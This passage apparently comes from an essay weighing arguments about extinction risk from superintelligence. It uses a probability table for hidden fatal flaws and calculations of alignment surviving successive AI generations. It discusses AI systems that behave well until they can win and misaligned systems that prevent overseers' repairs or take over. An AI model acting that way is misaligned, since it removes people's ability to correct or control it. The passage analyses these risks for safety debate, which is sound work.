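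They suspect that it would also be hard to answer every serious objection to the book's own argument. But the two sides don't need equally strong evidence. Someone who wants to build superintelligence soon should be able to show that extinction is very unlikely, while someone who wants to wait needs to show only that it is a realistic possibility and that the risk outweighs the harm of waiting. That harm could be great. Barrett and colleagues mention cures for cancer that arrive years later and countries that fall behind rivals who ignore the treaty.

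### Where the two sides part

The formula for partial tests can show how much depends on evidence from weaker systems. Let d be the chance, judged before seeing that evidence, that superintelligence would have a fatal flaw, and let m be the chance that the evidence would miss such a flaw. If developers find no fatal flaw, the chance that there still is one is as follows.

| Initial chance of a fatal flaw (d) | Evidence misses 90% of such flaws | Misses 50% | Misses 10% | Misses 1% |
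| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |

Yudkowsky's view belongs near the bottom left, because he expects present methods to fail and a capable system to behave well until it can win. People who expect lessons to transfer would choose a column further to the right. Even the lowest figure, 0.11%, would be a very high risk of extinction by the standards regulators apply to much smaller losses.

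Researchers can't measure m directly, since nobody can count flaws that every test has missed. They can check whether a method that fixes a problem in one model still works in a much more capable one. A long record of success would be good evidence that lessons transfer between such models. But every model in the record would have been too weak to take over, so the record couldn't rule out that a model would behave differently once it was strong enough to do so.

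The sides also disagree about whether success rates multiply. In the comments on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critic supposed that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step from one AI to its successor. It would then have an 82% chance of surviving 10 steps and a 50% chance of surviving 34. This calculation treats every step as a new attempt with its own chance of failure.

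If alignment is instead a property that an AI either has or lacks, an aligned system might reliably build aligned successors, and nearly all the risk would lie in whether the first one was aligned. A system with consistently good goals would also be about as safe on its millionth decision as on its first, so a required success rate per decision would miss the main danger. The critic doubts that optimists can assume this, because many of them expect alignment to emerge gradually as developers correct one kind of misbehaviour after another. Even thousands of such corrections don't guarantee good behaviour in a new case.

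The optimists' plan also depends on people and AI systems being able to repair mistakes along the way. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of turning an aligned system into a misaligned one, but overseers notice and fix half of the misaligned systems at the next step. The chance that the current system is aligned then settles at about 96%, however many steps there are. This works only as long as a misaligned system can't prevent the repair or do irreparable harm before it. Once a misaligned system can do either, a single one is enough for the plan to fail, and the chance of success is again the product of the chances of avoiding misalignment at each step.
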